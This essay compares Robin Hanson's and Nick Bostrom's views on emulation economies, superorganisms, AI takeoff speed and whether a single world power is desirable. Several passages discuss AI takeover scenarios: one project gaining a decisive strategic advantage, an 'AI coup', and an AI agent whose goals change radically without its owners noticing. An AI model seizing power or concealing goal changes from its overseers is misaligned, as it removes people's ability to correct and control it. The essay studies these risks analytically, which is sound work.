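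They also differ on whether the work would be pleasant. Hanson thinks most em lives would be worth living. Bostrom grants that emulations could live without illness in beautiful virtual surroundings, and that eager workers may turn out to be the most productive. But owners could adjust an emulation's mood directly, so its happiness would depend on which mood earned them the most money. People today rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom considers that a poor guide to such minds. Anxious workers might make fewer mistakes. He imagines one on a steep treadmill, with 49 years to go until its next break, which will also be its death. He does not predict this, but says nobody can rule it out.

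### Passages from an older paper

The chapter's bleakest pages draw less on Hanson. They reuse the two scenarios from Bostrom's own 2004 paper, often almost word for word, and he had circulated a draft of that paper in May 2001.

In one scenario, engineers learn to split an emulation's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Emulations outsource arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those that keep doing their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose their resources. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom acknowledges that this would not work if the modules had to be closely fitted to one another, as the parts of a human mind may be. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have given up music, friendship, play and everything else that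 does not raise output.

| Subject | Bostrom, 2004 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that sells arithmetic | Arithmetic-Modules Inc. | Gauss-Modules, Inc. |
| Emulations that do their own thinking | Hobbyists who grow vegetables or knit cardigans | The same |
| Aim of endless work | A better eighth decimal in some measure of output | The same |
| Share of living planets, in a thought experiment, where life dies out before intelligence | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
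| Display with no value in itself | A toad's croak | A toad's croak or a rabid dog's barking |

Art and play might survive as signals of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom gives the same three reasons for doubt in both texts: digital minds would probably not reproduce sexually, auditors could check their qualities with fewer resources, and many extravagant displays are worthless anyway. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 17*, one reader asked why people courting today do not show each other audited accounts, and another answered that the first person to try it would look odd.

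For the scenario of separated minds, note 25 of the chapter cites the 2004 paper, a 1996 essay by Alexander Chislenko and a 1988 work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paper had cited Chislenko and Moravec at the same point, and it cites Hanson in four notes, none of them about modules. One is the note on upload economics, two cite "Burning the Cosmic Commons", and one cites a paper on how hard it was for life to evolve. Bostrom also thanks Hanson for comments, so Hanson knew the argument before it was published, but nothing suggests that he supplied the idea of minds dissolving into modules.

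In 2004 Bostrom was already using Hanson's work to support his own conclusion that only a singleton could keep competition from eliminating whatever people value. It could, for example, tax outsourced thinking and subsidise conscious minds, while a smaller power that tried this would lose out to rivals that cared only about output. A singleton could also prevent a race to colonise space from wasting the "cosmic commons", as happens in Hanson's model. Bostrom left these proposals out of chapter 11, but its last part is about how a singleton might arise.

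### From many powers to one

Bostrom gives three ways a multipolar world could turn into a singleton (pages 176–184). One is a second leap in technology, such as emulations inventing an AI that improves itself. If research runs a thousand times faster than it does among humans, a power three days ahead of its nearest rival has a lead equal to about eight years of human work. That lead would matter much less if spying and copying sped up by the same factor.

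Superorganisms are another route, and Bostrom relies on Shulman for this idea. A superorganism is a group of emulations, usually copies of one original, whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Because its members accept deletion, the group can replace tired workers with fresh copies, test teaching methods on thousands of members, and keep only the best results. It can also trust its members, since it can test one copy thoroughly and erase the others before their loyalties drift.

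Shulman combines these advantages with a claim he cites from Hanson, that competition pushes an emulation's wage down to the cost of its hardware. Suppose that cost is $10,000 a year. If members of a superorganism are 10% more productive, it can offer $11,000 for the same hardware, which a selfish emulation cannot afford. Shulman also cites Hanson for the idea that the economy could double every few weeks. At that rate, a country full of superorganisms could quickly overtake one that bans them. Bostrom credits Shulman for superorganisms and does not mention Hanson. Part of the chapter's argument that many powers could give way to one therefore depends indirectly on Hanson's model of competition.

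Bostrom also seems to borrow a war example from Shulman. Shulman imagines a country that attacks first and loses 90% of its population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for selfish individuals, but a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies. Bostrom uses the same fraction to argue that retaliation would hardly deter digital minds with backups, though he does so a page before he first names Shulman. He then makes the idea of a superorganism more general by basing it on a shared goal. Copying alone does not guarantee such a goal, because a copy of a selfish person cares about itself and not about the original. A group of copies might also lack the range of talents of a mixed group.

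The remaining route is a treaty. Rival powers could gain a great deal by avoiding wars and arms races, but each would need to know that the others were keeping their promises. Lie detectors might help, although a leader could order a violation and then erase the memory of it. Shulman had proposed joint inspection teams of loyal copies from each side. Their superiors would regularly reset them to saved states so that they could not pass on secrets. Bostrom concentrates on an independent enforcer, and observes that one strong enough to overrule every signatory would itself be a singleton. The parties would still have to agree on how to share the gains, and a party that could commit itself first might refuse any deal that gave it less than 99% of them. Bostrom cites nothing by Hanson in this discussion.

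### Other signs of influence

Hanson's name first appears in the book's main text on page 2, next to his estimates of economic growth in successive eras, which illustrate how fast change could be. But Bostrom says on page 1 that he puts little weight on the pattern of ever faster growth, and on page 3 that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on it.

The acknowledgements suggest a similar distance. Bostrom thanks sixty people, including Hanson, for extensive discussions. He also thanks eleven people for especially detailed comments, including Sandberg and Shulman but not Hanson. Bostrom warns that he could not record every influence, and after more than fifteen years of contact he may have absorbed many of Hanson's ideas without remembering their source. Apart from the credit on page 160, Hanson appears in chapter 11 only in note 8, on growth, and in note 29,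 on the evolution of life.

Early readers interested in the chapter's subject still associated it with Hanson. *Superintelligence 17* describes its week on the chapter's opening as "fairly Robin Hanson themed", and *Superintelligence 18* calls him probably the foremost researcher on the finer details of an emulation economy. These posts do not show which passages came from him. In the second discussion, a participant whom another greeted as "Robin" called the idea of breeding workers to donate their wages "fanciful".

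## Where Hanson and Bostrom disagree about a single world power

Most of *Superintelligence* assumes that one project pulls far ahead of all the others, which Hanson considers very unlikely. He and Bostrom also disagree about whether a single world power is desirable, though both think something like one will probably form eventually.

### Whether one project could outgrow the world

In the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likelier than a slow one. His reasoning uses a simple formula, which Brundage (2015) discusses in *Taking superintelligence seriously*:

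rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. At first the developers supply all the effort. If they keep working at the same rate and the work gets no harder, the system improves by the same amount every month. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts doing most of the work itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the two effects cancel and improvement is steady again. Nobody can use the formula to predict the speed of a takeoff without knowing how recalcitrance behaves above the human level.

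To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader also needs its rivals to be far enough behind. Bostrom expects the gaps between AI projects to resemble the years or decades that separated countries in building nuclear weapons or rockets. If the leader's takeoff lasts only weeks, it will be over before the next project's begins. Bostrom concludes that without extensive collaboration beforehand, "a singleton is likely to emerge".

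His nuclear comparison also counts against him. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the United States used its own, and Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that it would have needed only another year or two without spies. The United States did not take over the world in those four years. A long lead is decisive only if its holder is able and willing to use it to stop everyone else.

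Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in July 2014. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental work better than people. But he doubted what he called a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources is weaker than a single human but within weeks can take over the world.

In Hanson's view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. Human brains contain many of these modules, and programmers have spent seventy years building libraries of software equivalents. A system able to innovate across the whole economy would need thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than everyone else, it would need much better versions of most of them, and Hanson thought building these would be far too much work for a project the size of the one that built the first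 nuclear weapons.

The rest of the world would also keep improving. A project that starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's research capacity must double its capacity about 13 more times than everyone else does to catch up. To do that in ten weeks, it must gain one doubling on them about every five days. Better software may well speed up the writing of better software, but if it does so for everybody, the project gains nothing on its rivals. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop others from using them, but the project would lose the income from selling them.

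Hanson argued from his nine years in AI research, during which he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, when industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

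A reader of the review objected that big changes often come from asking a new question, without any new tools. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade by treating the box as the thing to ship, when ships, lorries and ports already existed. The objection is a fair criticism of Hanson's emphasis on modules, but container shipping spread through many companies and did not give McLean power over the world.

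Hanson doubted that a local intelligence explosion was likely, but he made an important exception for brain emulations, or ems. An emulation that almost works is nearly useless, so the last step to one that works could bring a sudden gain. Emulation would also copy existing human intelligence into machines, so nobody would have to invent it module by module. A local explosion is therefore most plausible in the em scenario, which Hanson spent years describing.

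He also complained that Bostrom gave no real argument for a local explosion and assumed that readers already found it likely. That is too harsh, since Bostrom does argue for it, but Brundage agreed that the book "hardly settles the issue" and cited two further doubts. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which weakens the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's formula. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop machines not far above the human level. Such complexity might also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent.

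Hanson later put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%. The scenario requires an unusually large advance that improves almost every ability and stays secret inside one project, and he considers each of these features rare. The system must also become an agent with goals of its own, and those goals must change radically without its owners noticing.

Multiplying such conditions gives a low probability for that particular story, but not for every way AI could seize power. A reader quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* pointed out that some people, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, expect fairly smooth progress and still worry about an AI coup. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, another reader said that developers could miss a new system's abilities even if it were not superintelligent, because they did not know what their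 existing models could do.

### The leads between AI developers in 2026

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. This favours Hanson's view, because discoveries have spread among competitors much faster than nuclear weapons did. But the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gaps between public models may not reflect the real gaps.

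Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. It would easily be enough in Bostrom's fast takeoff and might be enough in a moderate one that lasted only months. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the change to a much faster economy to take roughly a decade. That would leave rivals plenty of time to catch up.

A lead also becomes more valuable if AI speeds up the leader's own research, which is the feedback in Bostrom's formula. If AI doubled a company's pace, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old rate.

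Even a project that doubled its pace would be nowhere near overtaking the world in weeks. If its competitors sped up equally, Hanson's point about shared feedback would apply, and no project would pull ahead.

Developments since 2014 fit Hanson's picture of intelligence less well. A single general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems and breaks old ciphers, and its developers did not have to build a separate module for each. It does seem possible to improve many abilities at once, but so far several companies have found a way to do so, rather than just one.

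### Whether competition would last

Even if no project wins the first race, Bostrom thinks a singleton could form later, for example through a second technological leap or a treaty. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he had already judged it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He noted that political units had grown over a long period from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might hold it back. A catastrophe could also build support for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

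Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than world government. A democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, and so could a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton only has to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

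Hanson also considers world government likely in the long run, partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that present forms of government seem to become less competent and less accountable as they get bigger, and that a world government built on them would meet strong resistance and probably not last long. The same limit on coordination would apply to ems unless they found a better way to govern themselves.

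Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and speculative markets advise on how to reach them. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he says it is finally getting substantial trials, 25 years after he invented it. If it works as well as he hopes, organisations could grow larger without becoming less competent. That would make a lasting world government easier to build, so futarchy could bring about the outcome that Bostrom expects.

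In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi combines both men's ideas. He asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and larger populations won the fights over land.

Assadi finds three things that could stop this from happening again: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or defences good enough for a community to ignore its rivals. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three fail, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, this minimum is 12.5%. For the minimum to be below 1%, each chance of failure would have to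 be about 20%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the calculation makes it hard to be confident that competition will end.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that several leading theories of international relations predict a world system of governance if humanity survives, with institutions that settle disputes and reduce rivalry between great powers. Such a system would be much less than a singleton, and it might not be enough to stop selection among digital minds.

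### Whether the competitors' lives would be good

If competition does last, Bostrom's worst fear is a rich economy full of workers who feel no joy, or feel nothing at all. Hanson thinks people are too quick to reject such futures. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject them to parents who consider disowning a child. He argues that foragers criticised neighbouring farmers and farmers criticised industrial life, so people today should expect their descendants to offend them too. He asks readers to first learn what those descendants would enjoy, what they would take pride in, and how they would criticise our era. If a reader still wants to disown them, Hanson writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

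In the discussion below the passage, a participant greeted as "Robin", almost certainly Hanson, disputed Bostrom's comparison of digital workers to slaves. He wrote that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave". He argued that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and that ems could live in luxury despite their low pay.

Other readers answered that competition would allow luxury only as long as it did not distract anyone from work. Workers who cared only about their jobs would eventually replace those who wanted beautiful rooms. He replied that pleasant surroundings need not be distracting. That may be true of rooms, but the general argument still applies to anything that reduces output even slightly.

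The same participant rejected the idea that machines could provide abundance for everyone. He wrote that this would require strict limits on population, which would mean plenty for people who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". This disagreement is more about ethics than economics. Someone who thinks that creating a modestly happy person makes the world better will see a crowded em economy as a great gain, while someone who gives no weight to people who never come into existence will mainly see the fall in living standards.

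Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they have different workers in mind. Hanson describes copies of human beings ("ems"), who can enjoy things and report on their own lives. Bostrom's bleakest scenarios come after a long period of editing and selection, so he could accept much of Hanson's account of the early em economy without changing his mind about what follows. Hanson's advice to look at the future from the point of view of its inhabitants also fails if they have no experiences.

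Hanson has since extended his plea to other kinds of AI. He thinks many people fear AIs for the same reasons people have feared unfamiliar human groups, and in September 2026 he published a post titled "Don't Other AIs". Prejudice may explain some of this fear, but that does not show the fear is mistaken, because an AI could be both unfairly disliked and dangerous.

### Remedy or danger

In 2005 Bostrom again cited Hanson's model of space colonisation as a reason to want a singleton. He added that a good singleton could end arms races and stop one group from using a technological lead to harm the rest of humanity.

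Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be dangerous. If a state today adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and it can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and it might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies inside it, but people would have to get the first one right. The post *Singleton* similarly says that a world government would help with most of the largest risks, but that a stable world tyranny would itself be one of them.

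In 2019 Bostrom gave a more general reason for wanting stronger world institutions. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

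Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. A general defence would require much stronger policing and global governance.

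Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, had already replied to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. He called himself a big fan of Bostrom, but objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance without looking for new dangers. The earlier version said almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the grounds that they were well known. The published article does discuss them, according to a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. The same comment quotes Bostrom as writing that the strength of the reason his hypothesis gives for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

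Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because he had never seen data showing it. In an addition to *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he quoted Bostrom's colleague Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality per dollar. An AK-47 and a nuclear bomb were about equal by that measure, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, because a single discovery could make mass killing easy without any earlier trend.

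Hanson warned that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can support less government as easily as more, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. He offered his own extreme scenario in his writing on world government, which he compared to a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal. That person must get through a thousand months in a row to reach 83, and a world government would have to avoid such a turn for far longer. One reader calculated that a world government with the same yearly risk of suicide as an average person, about 13 in 100,000, would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

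The analogy is loose, because a government is made up of many people and usually changes course slowly. Other readers noted that war between states is the main way humanity might destroy itself now, and that a world government could disarm those states. Despite these objections, Hanson is still right that even a very small yearly risk becomes large if a single institution has to last for tens of thousands of years and nothing outside it can correct its mistakes.

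Hanson and Bostrom disagree most clearly about space. Bostrom wants a singleton to stop a wasteful race for the stars, while Hanson fears that a world government would stop people from going at all. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, probably written in 2026, Hanson worries most about a futarchy that is very good at pursuing a bad goal. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents pleased, it might prevent rivals from arising while humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction". If it instead had a long-term goal that ruled out collapse, it might get people to the stars.

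Hanson's fear of extinction comes from his recent work on cultural drift, the idea that cultures change in harmful ways when there is too little competition to weed out the failures. This idea gives him another reason to distrust a single world culture, but he does not want to return to uncontrolled rivalry. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".
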